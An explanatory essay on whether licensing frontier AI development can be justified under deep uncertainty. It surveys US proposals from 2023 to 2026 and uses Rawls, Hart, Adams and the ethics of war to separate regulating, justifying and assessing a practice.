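# Can Licensing Frontier AI Development Be Justified Under Uncertainty?

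## What is a licence for frontier AI, and what is in dispute?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and models still in training that would match or exceed them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise case law and tutor a child in algebra, whereas a narrow model does one kind of job, such as recommending videos. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers.

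A licensing regime for frontier AI would forbid companies to develop or deploy frontier models without advance permission from a public authority, which would set conditions and could withdraw the permission. Development here means training or modifying a model, and deployment means using it within the company or making it available to the public. States already license airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers, and few people want to abolish those licences. Frontier AI is a more unusual candidate because people disagree about how dangerous it is, and some think nobody should build it at all.

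The frontier also moves, so a legislator who wants a fixed threshold must choose something to measure. Most American bills use the amount of computation used in training, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework*. This is counted in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. A proposal Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ such operations, but only if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026).

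In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable general models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" lets rules apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. Computation is easier to measure, but it is only a stand-in for ability, because better data or a cleverer algorithm can give a model the same abilities with less computation.

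### Licences and their alternatives

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, defined a permit in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) as "permission to do something that would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". Under a permit scheme, such as driving licences, the legislature forbids an activity to everyone, and an agency then lifts the prohibition for particular applicants. The agency keeps power over the permit after granting it. In the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), which governs how US agencies make decisions, "licensing" includes suspending a licence, revoking it and attaching conditions to it.

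The alternatives differ mainly in whether a developer may begin before an authority has agreed.

| Instrument | What the rule demands | May a developer start without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority who you are and what you are building | Yes, after filing |
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report stated facts, such as a safety plan | Yes |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it has happened | Yes |
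| Licence | Get permission first and keep to its conditions | No |
| Moratorium | Stop until stated conditions are met | No, and nobody grants permission in the meantime |
| Permanent ban | Never do it | No |

In practice the rows overlap. ACUS places permits on a continuum between exemption, where the state leaves an activity alone, and prohibition. General permits are close to exemption, since an agency approves a whole category of activity and lets anyone who fits the description proceed. Sometimes an applicant need only register, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. Specific permits, for which the agency studies each application and writes terms to suit it, are close to prohibition. The strictest take so much money and time to obtain that they closely resemble bans. How restrictive a licence is therefore depends on its conditions. A frontier AI licence that any company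 could get by filing a form would amount to registration, while one that required a proof of safety that nobody can yet supply would work as a moratorium.

ACUS recommends specific permits where an activity's effects are large and vary from case to case, and where the agency needs detailed information and close monitoring. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But ACUS also treats an agency's wish to encourage an activity as a reason to use a general permit, so people who disagree about whether to encourage frontier AI will also disagree about which kind of permit to use.

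The legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system". The worry is that a government that can forbid broadly and then make exceptions at its discretion will abuse that discretion. Biber and Ruhl (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, agreed that the power is vast and open to abuse, but thought that Epstein had otherwise caricatured it and that general permits would address many of the concerns.

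### Where a licence can attach

Developers make a frontier model in three stages, and Smith (2024) pointed out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that legislators could require a licence at any of them. First, a developer secures computing hardware, typically thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, which many developers rent from a cloud provider. The developer then trains the model, which begins as random numbers and acquires its abilities by processing enormous quantities of data. Finally, the developer deploys the model.

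Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a licence for each stage would work. Microsoft supplies the data centres, so it would need a licence approving them for training frontier models. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model in an approved centre and, once the model was finished, another licence to offer it to customers. The regulator could require protection against theft at the data centre, tests for dangerous abilities at intervals during training, and monitoring of the model after release.

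A single licence could instead run from before training to the end of the model's life. Alternatively, the state could license only deployment and refuse the licence to a company that had trained its model carelessly. The licence could also go to the company rather than the model, a choice that Anderljung and colleagues left open. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI statutes of any kind should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

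Licensing only the release of a model, much as medicines must pass tests before a company may sell them, would come too late to prevent some harms. An unreleased model can be stolen. It consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model, whatever the regulator later decides about its release. Smith gives the case of a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured computing cluster. A developer can also use a model without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues observed that developers put models to work internally and have paid testers try them well before any wide release, and that a company might never release a model, using it instead to produce intellectual property for sale. Anthropic's 2026 proposal names AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, as Quartz reported, and a company could run that risk without any outside customers.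 Conditions on past training, enforced when a developer applies to release a model, give careful developers a reason to stay careful but do not constrain a developer that never applies.

Requiring permission at the development stage has precedents. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors. A development licence also burdens research, which a release licence largely avoids. Anderljung and colleagues warned that this burden could fall on work to make AI safer, and that small firms would feel the expense most.

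### From the proposals of 2023 to 2026

The two best-known early proposals date from 2023. Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, recommended safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and some means of enforcing the standards. Licensing was the most preventive means they considered. They thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and possibly excessive for that year's models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) proposed that an independent body license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to manage risks, test before deployment, govern their data and report incidents, and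 the body could audit applicants. Two campaign groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, endorsed a similar scheme in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, adding that a developer should have to show that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI also openly favoured licensing at the time. Congress did not enact the framework, and the states that legislated, including California and New York, chose disclosure instead. By 2026, however, legislators were considering licensing again. In November, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described a bill gaining support among Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress.

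### Risk and deeper kinds of uncertainty

Regulators usually define risk as probability multiplied by impact. A car insurer with records of thousands of similar drivers might estimate that a driver has a 2% chance of a £5,000 crash each year. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × £5,000, or £100, which the insurer can use to set a premium.

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know what might happen but have no reliable odds. Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend a friend £5,000 to start a kind of business that nobody has tried. They know the friend might not repay the money, but not how likely that is. If the chance of losing it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the expected loss could be anywhere from £50 to £2,500, which is too wide a range to guide the decision.

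Deep uncertainty is the broader term, covering both the lender's situation and cases where some of the possible outcomes are unknown. For example, parents choosing a school to prepare a five-year-old for work in 2070 cannot list the jobs that will exist then, let alone assign probabilities to them.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, put frontier models in this last category because people are unsure both what the effects will be and how likely each one is. Fry contrasted this with European meat inspection, where the hazard is a known bacterium, such as *Salmonella*, that a laboratory can test for. Approval regulation means licensing a product based on required tests, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) listed Knightian uncertainty about harms as one reason a simple version of approval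 regulation would suit frontier AI badly.

Fry's description fits some hazards better than others. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released on a restricted basis in April 2026, can find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Testers can measure this kind of ability, even if the measurement does not give the odds of a disastrous attack. A permanent loss of human control over AI has never happened, so there is no comparable record to consult.

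### Three disputes

People who argue about licensing frontier AI are often arguing about different things. Some disagree about facts, namely how likely a catastrophe is and how much a licence would reduce the chance. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the bill because he thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Experts' estimates differ enormously, but evidence could in principle bring them together.

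Evidence would not end the dispute over values. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the same bill while holding that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Cerón Uribe's conclusion, "we shouldn't be playing such games", rests on a view about gambling with such stakes, not on a forecast that the gamble will fail. Two people could accept the same odds and still disagree about whether to take the gamble. A patient whose disease AI-assisted research might cure loses something with each year of delay, and may weigh that loss differently from someone who ranks the survival of humanity above every other good. The demand that benefits outweigh risks leaves open how much benefit would make up for a given risk.

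Who has the authority to decide is also in dispute. The Center for American Progress accepted that the Trump administration's restrictions on Mythos in June 2026 may have been legitimate, but objected that the president had taken control of model releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The states' authority is also at stake. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government power to stop unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, so a voter might support one provision and oppose the other.

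### Three camps

A practice is an organised activity that many people take part in. The practice at issue here is building frontier AI, and opinions on whether it should continue fall roughly into three camps.

Prohibitionists hold that frontier AI should not be developed. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He is a prohibitionist only about superintelligence, since *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his bill with Casar, would let development of other advanced AI resume after a pause, subject to federal approval. But the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban might reach models that their makers regard as ordinary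 frontier AI.

Some people support frontier AI development only under strict rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic, which builds frontier models, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

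Permissive supporters think that development should go ahead largely unhindered. The most powerful of them is President Donald Trump, whose administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". In September 2026, according to Cappelletti, Trump was still resisting calls for more oversight. Even this position has exceptions, such as the restrictions on Mythos.

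A person's camp does not determine whether they support licensing. A prohibitionist may support a licence as the closest thing to a ban that can pass, and someone in the permissive camp may accept a light one if it replaces a patchwork of state laws.

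## How do regulating, justifying and assessing a practice differ?

Suppose a licensing law is in force and a company applies to train a model with ten times the computation of its last one. The law requires the company to protect the weights against theft, test for dangerous abilities at intervals during training, and name an officer who can stop the run. The official handling the application wants to know whether the company has met these rules. A legislator reading the same file might ask whether the rules are any good. A protester thinks nobody should train such a model, whatever the rules say, and a journalist is finding out how many AI companies keep their published safety promises. These four people could argue about the application without disagreeing, because each is asking a different question.

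### The judge and the legislator

Philosophers developed some of the best tools for separating these questions in debates about punishment. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls (1955) argued that justifying a practice differs from justifying an act that falls under its rules. Punishment, his main example, had two rival defences. Retributivists held that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their guilt, while utilitarians held that only future consequences matter, so the state should punish only if doing so benefits society.

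Rawls imagined a son asking his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. But if the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father has to give a different kind of reason, such as that it lets people sleep in peace. A judge deciding J's case looks back at what J did, while a legislator deciding whether to have prisons looks ahead to their effects on society. Retributive arguments therefore suit the judge and utilitarian arguments suit the legislator. Rawls thought that recognizing this removes much of the conflict between the two theories.

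The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if a cruel crime had become common, nobody could catch the culprits, and everyone could be made to believe the man was guilty. Rawls replied by asking who would have the authority to do this. He imagined an institution, "telishment", in which senior judges and other officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it would serve society. It is hard to see how anyone could check these officials. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty, or whether they might be framed next. Punishment deters partly because people can find out the penalty for an offence beforehand, and telishment would be like a shop where customers learn the price after agreeing to buy. The institution would therefore almost certainly not be useful, even if a single hanging might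 look useful.

We can test a licensing official's discretion in the same way. Suppose the company has met every condition, but the official refuses the licence because they think the world would be better off without the model. The official may be right, but we would have to defend a rule that lets officials refuse anyone on their overall judgement, and under such a rule no company could know how to qualify. A legislature can still grant some discretion, as it does when it lets judges choose a sentence within limits. Rawls also accepted that a practice can excuse people from a rule when following it would have extremely severe consequences, and a licensing statute could include an emergency clause for that purpose.

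Rawls's reply to Carritt rests on a prediction about how telishment would work. Someone who favours wide discretion over AI could make a different prediction about it: that it would create only a little unpredictability for a handful of companies, which is worth accepting to stop a catastrophic training run. That is an argument about which rules to have, and an official who applies the rules is not in a position to settle it.

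### What an institution is for, and whom it may touch

In *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment* (1959), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the "general justifying aim" of punishment from its "distribution", meaning the rules on whom the state may punish. According to Gardner's *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* (2008), Hart took the aim to be reducing future wrongdoing, and counted the suffering of the person punished against punishment even when that person was guilty. Hart did not think this aim could explain why the state should punish only offenders, since punishing an innocent person might also deter others. *Hart's combined theory* (2014), a set of Pomona College course notes, traces the restriction to the idea that fairness requires giving people a real opportunity to avoid punishment by obeying the law.

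Rawls hoped that the usefulness of the whole system would be enough to explain why it protects the innocent. Hart disagreed. He accepted that a state might be right to punish an innocent person in an extreme case, but thought it would then sacrifice something other than usefulness. Gardner thinks Hart missed part of Rawls's point, since a rule can itself give people a reason to follow it, and breaking it can be regrettable even if every rule in the system serves the same value.

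This disagreement would matter to a regulator considering whether to refuse a careful company a licence in order to frighten careless ones into behaving better. On Hart's view, the refusal would be unfair to the careful company even if it worked. It would be far less unfair than jailing an innocent person, and a company has a weaker claim to a licence than a person has to liberty. Still, the designers of a licensing regime need to specify both the regime's purpose and which applicants it may burden.

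### Separating the questions

Rawls's legislator has two jobs, deciding whether to have an institution and deciding what its rules should be. Combining them did little harm when the subject was punishment because, as Rawls noted, only a few people reject punishment entirely. Far more people oppose frontier AI, so the two jobs need separate names. Regulating a practice means deciding which rules should bind the people who engage in it, and justifying a practice means showing that it should exist at all. Assessing a practice means using evidence and a stated standard to judge how it is going. The official's question about the company is narrower than all three because it concerns a single act under existing rules.

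| Question about the application | Who asks it | What counts as an answer | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company meet the rules? | The licensing official, or a court on appeal | A finding on each condition | The application, test results, an inspection of the data centre |
| Are the rules good? (regulating) | Legislators and the agency that drafts the rules | Reasons to prefer these rules to other possible rules | The effects of similar rules, the cost of compliance, how easily companies can evade them |
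| Should such training happen at all? (justifying) | Citizens, their representatives, and engineers deciding whether to take part | Reasons for having the practice rather than not having it | Forecasts of benefits and harms, other ways to get the benefits, moral argument about who may bear the risk |
| How is the industry doing by its own safety standards? (assessing) | Auditors, journalists, insurers and the companies themselves | A verdict against a stated standard | Incident records, audits, comparisons of promises with conduct |

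The legislator and the protester make different comparisons. A legislator considering a rule that requires weekly tests might compare it with one that requires monthly tests, assuming the training will go ahead. The protester compares a world with the new model to a world without it. Evidence that weekly tests catch more problems would help the legislator a great deal but might not change the protester's view at all.

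### Finding a standard for assessment

An assessor can draw a standard from the aim of the practice itself. In *The Concept of Legitimacy*, the philosopher N. P. Adams (2022) proposes a general account on which calling something legitimate means saying that it meets minimal standards based on that aim. Participants use these standards to exclude things that the official rules wrongly let in. Suppose a football season exists to identify the best team. A win against opponents whose best players are injured counts under the rules, but it is poor evidence of quality, so people may say that it should not count. The standards have to be low, because people who overrode the rules at every small failing would destabilise the practice.

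Suppose the AI industry has pledged to test every model for dangerous abilities, and the company runs its tests with the model's strongest features switched off. The company has technically kept the pledge. But its tests cannot reveal what a safety test is supposed to reveal, so by Adams's standard they are not legitimate, and the journalist should not count them. Gatekeeping therefore sets a minimum standard for assessment, but the journalist would need more demanding standards to judge how good the remaining tests were.

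Assessment also works from inside the practice. Adams sets aside problems that people may see from other perspectives, so a practice could meet all its own standards and still have an aim that outsiders reject. The aim can also be hard to identify. Adams warns in *Legitimacy and Institutional Purpose* against taking an organisation's word for its purpose, and points out that the Ku Klux Klan's 1921 constitution professed a desire for justice and fraternity among all mankind. An AI company might sincerely profess safety and also have investors who expect growth. The assessor then has to decide which aim to measure the company against.

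### Mistaken inferences

An official who grants the company a licence has found only that it met the conditions, though the company may announce that the state has found its work to be right. The official has not considered whether such models should exist, just as the judge who sentenced J did not consider whether society should have prisons. The legislature may have considered that question, or it may have passed the law because there were too few votes for a ban. What a permit expresses about the activity is a separate question. Rawls expected some readers to conclude that people are justified whenever they follow the practices of their society, and he called that interpretation "entirely wrong". He wrote that people can be as radical as they like, as long as they aim their radicalism at the practice.

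Opponents of AI can make the reverse mistake and conclude that because the activity is wrong, no rule for it can be good. Hart discussed laws in Nazi Germany that forbade people to help the sick or destitute of some racial group. In a passage that Pomona College reproduces, he argued that punishing people who had not broken these laws would have been "a further special iniquity". The rule that only offenders may be punished kept some value even when the laws were evil. Hart's example concerns wicked laws rather than a wicked activity, so the analogy is imperfect. But if companies are going to train large models anyway, a rule that stops thieves from copying the weights makes the situation less bad, and the protester can say so without approving of the training.

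Some activities are so wrong that writing licence conditions for them would be grotesque. Adams compares human trafficking with a club that helps its members cheat on their partners more efficiently. Both have immoral purposes, but Adams thinks that the state may not forcibly shut down the club, whereas a trafficking ring has no right to operate. Adams gives no general rule for where the line falls. A prohibitionist who rejects every possible rule for frontier AI would have to show that it belongs in the same category as trafficking, not just that it is wrong. It would take a separate argument to establish whether rules can be fully justified while people still dispute the practice.

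A good safety record can mislead people too. Suppose assessors find that no AI developer has had a serious accident in ten years. The industry may have set itself easy standards, and ten years is a short time in which to detect a rare disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, independently of other years, the chance of ten clean years would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the record would look much the same as if the risk were zero. It also wouldn't show whether the benefits were worth having or whether the people exposed to the risk had any say in it. A bad record wouldn't show that the practice should end, since better rules might fix the problem.

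The answers are still relevant to each other. If half the companies rig their tests, the legislator has a reason to rewrite the testing rule. If no workable rule would stop the rigging, the case for allowing the training gets weaker. But each inference needs an extra premise about what rules can achieve or how much risk is acceptable, and someone has to defend that premise.

### Baseball, driving and training a model

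Applying Rawls to AI raises a problem, because he reserved the word "practice" for activities that a system of rules defines. His example was baseball. People can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood without the rules of baseball, but they can't steal a base, because the rules create that act. Philosophers call such rules constitutive, since they create the activity they govern. Regulative rules, such as traffic rules, govern things that people could do anyway. Reiland (2023), in *Regulative rules*, describes a regulative rule as a general requirement, prohibition or permission that is in force because an authority enacted it or a community accepted it. He notes that some philosophers treat constitutive rules as a subset of regulative ones, so the two kinds may overlap.

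Training a model is more like driving than like stealing a base, because it can be done without the rules that regulate it. Companies trained large models before there were any laws on the subject, and a company that trained one without a licence would still have a trained model. In Rawls's account, a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion either has not understood the game or is joking. A developer who asks to skip the licence because a particular run is harmless may deserve a refusal, but the request makes sense and shows no misunderstanding of what training is.

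This weakens Rawls's claim that when a practice defines an act, the only way to defend the act is to point to the practice. A batter can explain a walk to first base by citing the rules. An engineer who says "we had a licence" has explained why the training was legal, but not why anyone should build the model. People can reasonably ask the engineer that question as well as the legislature. Rawls suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and thought his account more useful for understanding legal arguments.

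His account fits licensing well because licensing is a legal practice. Nobody can grant, suspend or revoke a licence unless a law has created the office and its powers, so the difference between the official's job and the legislator's applies fully.

A weaker form of the distinction also holds for AI development. As Reiland explains, a rule can be in force whatever the merits of the reasons behind it. New York's traffic rules apply to visiting drivers even if nobody has told the drivers about them. Similarly, the official can establish that the company needs a licence without deciding whether the requirement is wise, let alone whether anyone should train such models. Rawls called the alternative the summary view. It treats rules as rules of thumb that record how past cases turned out, and people may set them aside when a new case looks different. A company that took this view of the licensing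 requirement would decide for itself when to follow it.

### Can the practice supply its own principles?

The legislator still needs some way to tell good rules from bad ones. One view, which the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni named "practice-dependence" in 2008, is that the principles for judging rules must come partly from the practice they will govern. On this view, there can be general ideals, such as equal concern for everyone, but what they require depends on the relationships between the people in the practice.

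In *Recover it from the facts as we know them*, Jubb (2016) illustrates this with a dispute about camping. G. A. Cohen argued for socialism by describing a camping trip on which people help each other because help is needed, without expecting a return. Miriam Ronzoni objected that camping trips are short and voluntary. Families last much longer and are harder to leave, so their members need some protection from each other's demands, and a principle that suits a campsite could be oppressive at home. By the same reasoning, a legislator should look closely at how companies build frontier models before copying the licensing rules for medicines or aircraft.

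That requires somebody to say what the practice is and what it is for. Lægaard (2019), in *The Role of Interpretation of Existing Practice in Normative Political Argument*, tried the method on Denmark's regulation of religion. The Danish state has an established Lutheran church, which it supports partly from taxes that non-members also pay. Other approved religious communities get tax exemptions and can conduct legally valid marriages. The system looks fairly equal if it covers only these other communities, because the same criteria apply to all of them, but highly unequal if it also includes the established church. The verdict depends on where one draws the boundary, and the method offers no neutral way to draw it. Lægaard adds that when an institution has no clear purpose, any claim about its purpose is a political attempt to control how people define it.

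Frontier AI has the same difficulty. It seems to call for freedom of inquiry if it is described as scientific research, product testing if it is described as manufacturing, and close state control if it is described as weapons development. The company and the protester will not choose the same description. The protester also has a deeper complaint, that principles drawn from a practice's purpose seem to assume that the purpose is worth pursuing. Lægaard argues that practice-dependence must either tolerate basic features of existing institutions that may be unjust or admit so many exceptions that it makes little difference. Jubb defends the method but agrees that its supporters have neglected rival interpretations of the practices they discuss.

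Lægaard prefers reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Existing institutions get no special authority in this process. A legislator using it would still need to know how the company trains its models, since sensible conditions depend on such details. But both the company's account of what the training is for and the protester's conviction that it should stop would be open to challenge.

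## Can rules be justified while the practice itself is disputed?

A legislature may have to vote on a licensing law long before its citizens agree on whether anyone should build frontier AI. Some people think nobody can justify the rules for an activity without first justifying the activity. Others think the rules can be justified separately, but they disagree about how, and a law that meets one standard may fail another.

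### Four positions

On the dependence view, the rules stand or fall with the practice:

1. A licence permits its holder to develop frontier AI.
2. The state should not permit what nobody ought to do.
3. So a licensing law is justified only if it is acceptable for somebody to develop frontier AI.
4. Nobody has settled whether it is.
5. So nobody can yet say that a licensing law is justified.

On the independence view, the rules are justified by the harm they prevent:

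1. Companies will develop frontier AI whether or not they ought to.
2. Licensing rules would make that development less harmful.
3. If an activity will go on anyway, rules that make it less harmful are justified, provided they don't cost too much.
4. So a licensing law is justified, even if frontier AI is not.

The convergence view relies on the reasons that people already have:

1. Rules are justified to a person who has good reasons of their own to accept them.
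2. Prohibitionists, conditional supporters and permissive supporters all have such reasons to accept a licensing law, though the reasons differ.
3. So the law is justified to all of them, although they disagree about frontier AI.

On the provisional view, the rules are a way of finding out whether the practice is justified:

1. Nobody yet knows whether developing frontier AI is justified.
2. Some of the missing evidence can come only from developing models under supervision.
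3. A licence produces this evidence and lets the state stop development if the evidence is bad.
4. So a licensing law is justified for now.

### The laws of war

War is a good test of the dependence and independence views because its detailed rules apply even to people who should not be fighting. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *Laws of War* that the UN Charter allows a state to use force against another state only in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authorisation. Once a war has begun, however, the same rules bind both sides. Invading and defending soldiers alike may shoot at enemy soldiers but not at prisoners. If the law should never permit what nobody ought to do, these rules look indefensible, since they let the invaders kill people who are protecting their homes.

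The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended the rules of war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) on the grounds that soldiers on opposite sides are moral equals. The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that people who start wars have no licence to do so, but that "there is a license for soldiers", whichever side they are on. His example was Erwin Rommel, the German general who burned Hitler's order to kill enemy soldiers found behind German lines. Walzer thought it would be odd to praise Rommel for sparing prisoners while also blaming him for Hitler's war, because he would then be like an intruder who murders most of a household and spares the grandmother.

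Walzer had two main reasons for treating soldiers as equals. First, they do not choose their wars, and many are very young, know little about the politics and believe they owe their government obedience. Second, they threaten each other, and Walzer held that people who bear arms are dangerous and therefore lose their right not to be attacked.

In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan (2006) rejected both reasons. You don't lose your right not to be attacked by fighting back against a malicious attacker, and neither does a soldier who resists an unjust invasion. An invader who kills that soldier therefore kills an innocent person for an unjust end. Ignorance or fear may reduce the invader's blame, but it does not make the killing permissible. McMahan also rejected the reply that soldiers consent to the danger, as boxers do. He thought it absurd to say this of people whom an invasion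 has forced to fight, and pointed out that an unjust war also has victims who are not soldiers.

This seems to help the dependence view, but McMahan did not conclude that the law should forbid soldiers on the unjust side to fight. Most soldiers believe their war is just, and governments that start unjust wars declare them just, so if the law gave extra permissions to the just side, both sides would use them. McMahan also thought that prosecuting soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side would, at present, do more harm than good. He saw that his position was uncomfortable, because the law would knowingly permit serious wrongs, perhaps even a form of murder. He answered that a lawmaker who permits a wrong so that fewer people will commit wrongs is unlike someone who commits one murder to prevent several, but he admitted that more needed to be said about this.

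The philosopher Henry Shue reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Laws of War, Morality, and International Politics* (2013), he argued that Walzer and McMahan were both wrong to tie the case for equal rules to the moral status of individual fighters. He thought it should depend on the conditions in which the rules have to work. No institution has recognised authority to tell every state that its war is unjustified, and soldiers in combat know almost nothing about the people they are shooting at. In *Limiting the Killing in War* (2012), Dill and Shue argued that the best rules for war are based on the premise that nobody can make war fully justified.

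If McMahan or Shue is right, the second premise of the dependence argument is false as a general principle. The best available law may permit people to do things they ought not to do. *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War* calls the question of which laws would be morally best "the morality of law" and places it between general morality and the law itself.

Part of this reasoning applies to AI. Each developer may believe that it is the responsible one, so a law that let only well-motivated companies train models would restrain nobody. But the comparison also gives some support to the dependence view. The laws of war regulate how soldiers fight but do not authorise wars. A licensing agency would approve a training run before it began, which is more like authorising a war than regulating how it is fought.

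The laws of war also treat both sides alike partly because nobody can judge a war and enforce the judgement. McMahan hoped that an impartial international court might one day rule on which wars are just, and thought the law could then start to treat the two sides differently. A state that licenses AI companies already has courts, inspectors and the power to refuse a licence. If it could enforce a ban, it would need some other reason for permitting development it believed to be wrong.

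A defender of licensing could reply that where AI development is already legal, a licensing law grants no new permission. Such a law permits less than open development and more than a ban, so we need to know which we would have without it.

### Would development continue anyway?

The independence argument assumes that the alternative to licensed development is unlicensed development, and leaves out the possibility of little or no development. This is fair only if companies will carry on developing frontier AI regardless.

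There is a good case that developers will keep building frontier AI even if they fear it could cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes such developers as facing a collective action problem. Each might prefer that everyone stop, but a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and does little to reduce the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%, and the company still builds frontier models.

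Countries face the same problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States stopped and China kept up its pace, China would catch up in about seven months and could then go further. A joint agreement might still leave out other states, and one with enough chips could catch up quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Finke adds that limiting computation would not by itself halt progress.

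Yet rival states have sometimes restrained themselves. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recall that the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons failed. But in the following decades, American scientists built a case against missile defences, cultivated links with Soviet colleagues and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Finke adds that the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted an unprecedented level of international inspection because they took the danger of nuclear war so seriously. However, missile defences did not promise the profits that AI does, and the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002.

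It also matters who says that development will happen anyway. A small country with no AI companies can treat it as a given. The US Congress can't, because its own decision would strongly affect whether development continued. A member of Congress who votes for a licence instead of a ban because "it will happen anyway" is partly predicting how Congress will vote. Even if some development would continue under a ban, it might be slower and smaller. The legislator should then compare the licence with that reduced activity, not with an unregulated race.

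Licensing could itself make the premise that a state cannot prevent development true or false. A company can use its licence to raise money and hire staff, which would make development harder to stop. But the inspectors and chip registers that a licensing regime needs are also what a state would need to enforce a ban, so once they existed, the premise might no longer hold.

This can reverse the argument. Suppose, leaving aside the benefits of AI, that unlicensed development would do 100 units of expected harm and licensed development 60. If development is certain either way, the licence prevents 40 units of expected harm. But if rejecting the licence has a 50% chance of leading to a fully effective ban, the expected harm without a licence is 0.5 × 100, or 50, which is less than the 60 expected with one. A supporter of the independence view therefore has to estimate how licensing affects the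 chance of a ban, as well as how much safer it makes development.

### Agreement for different reasons

The convergence view seems to avoid such forecasts, since it requires only that each camp have its own reasons to accept the rules. Rawls, whose early work on punishment distinguished the role of judges from that of legislators, later developed the best-known version of this idea. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could stay united when its citizens hold opposing religious and moral doctrines, and suggested that they might support the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own doctrines. For example, one person believes that their faith requires toleration, another values individual freedom as John Stuart Mill did, and a third thinks that political values such as fairness are enough by themselves.

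Rawls distinguished this overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement that lasts only while neither side can do better. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was only because neither side was strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, people would go on supporting the arrangement even if their own side gained power.

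A frontier AI licence would probably fail this test. Prohibitionists with enough votes would replace it with a ban, and a permissive majority would repeal it. The licence would be a modus vivendi, which could still be worth having, as a truce is. The test may be too strict for an ordinary statute, since Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) observed that people who disagree about principles often agree about particular results. People can support the same law protecting endangered species, some because they think we have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might provide a medicine. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing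 on the deeper theory. He contrasted it with Rawls's hope that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles.

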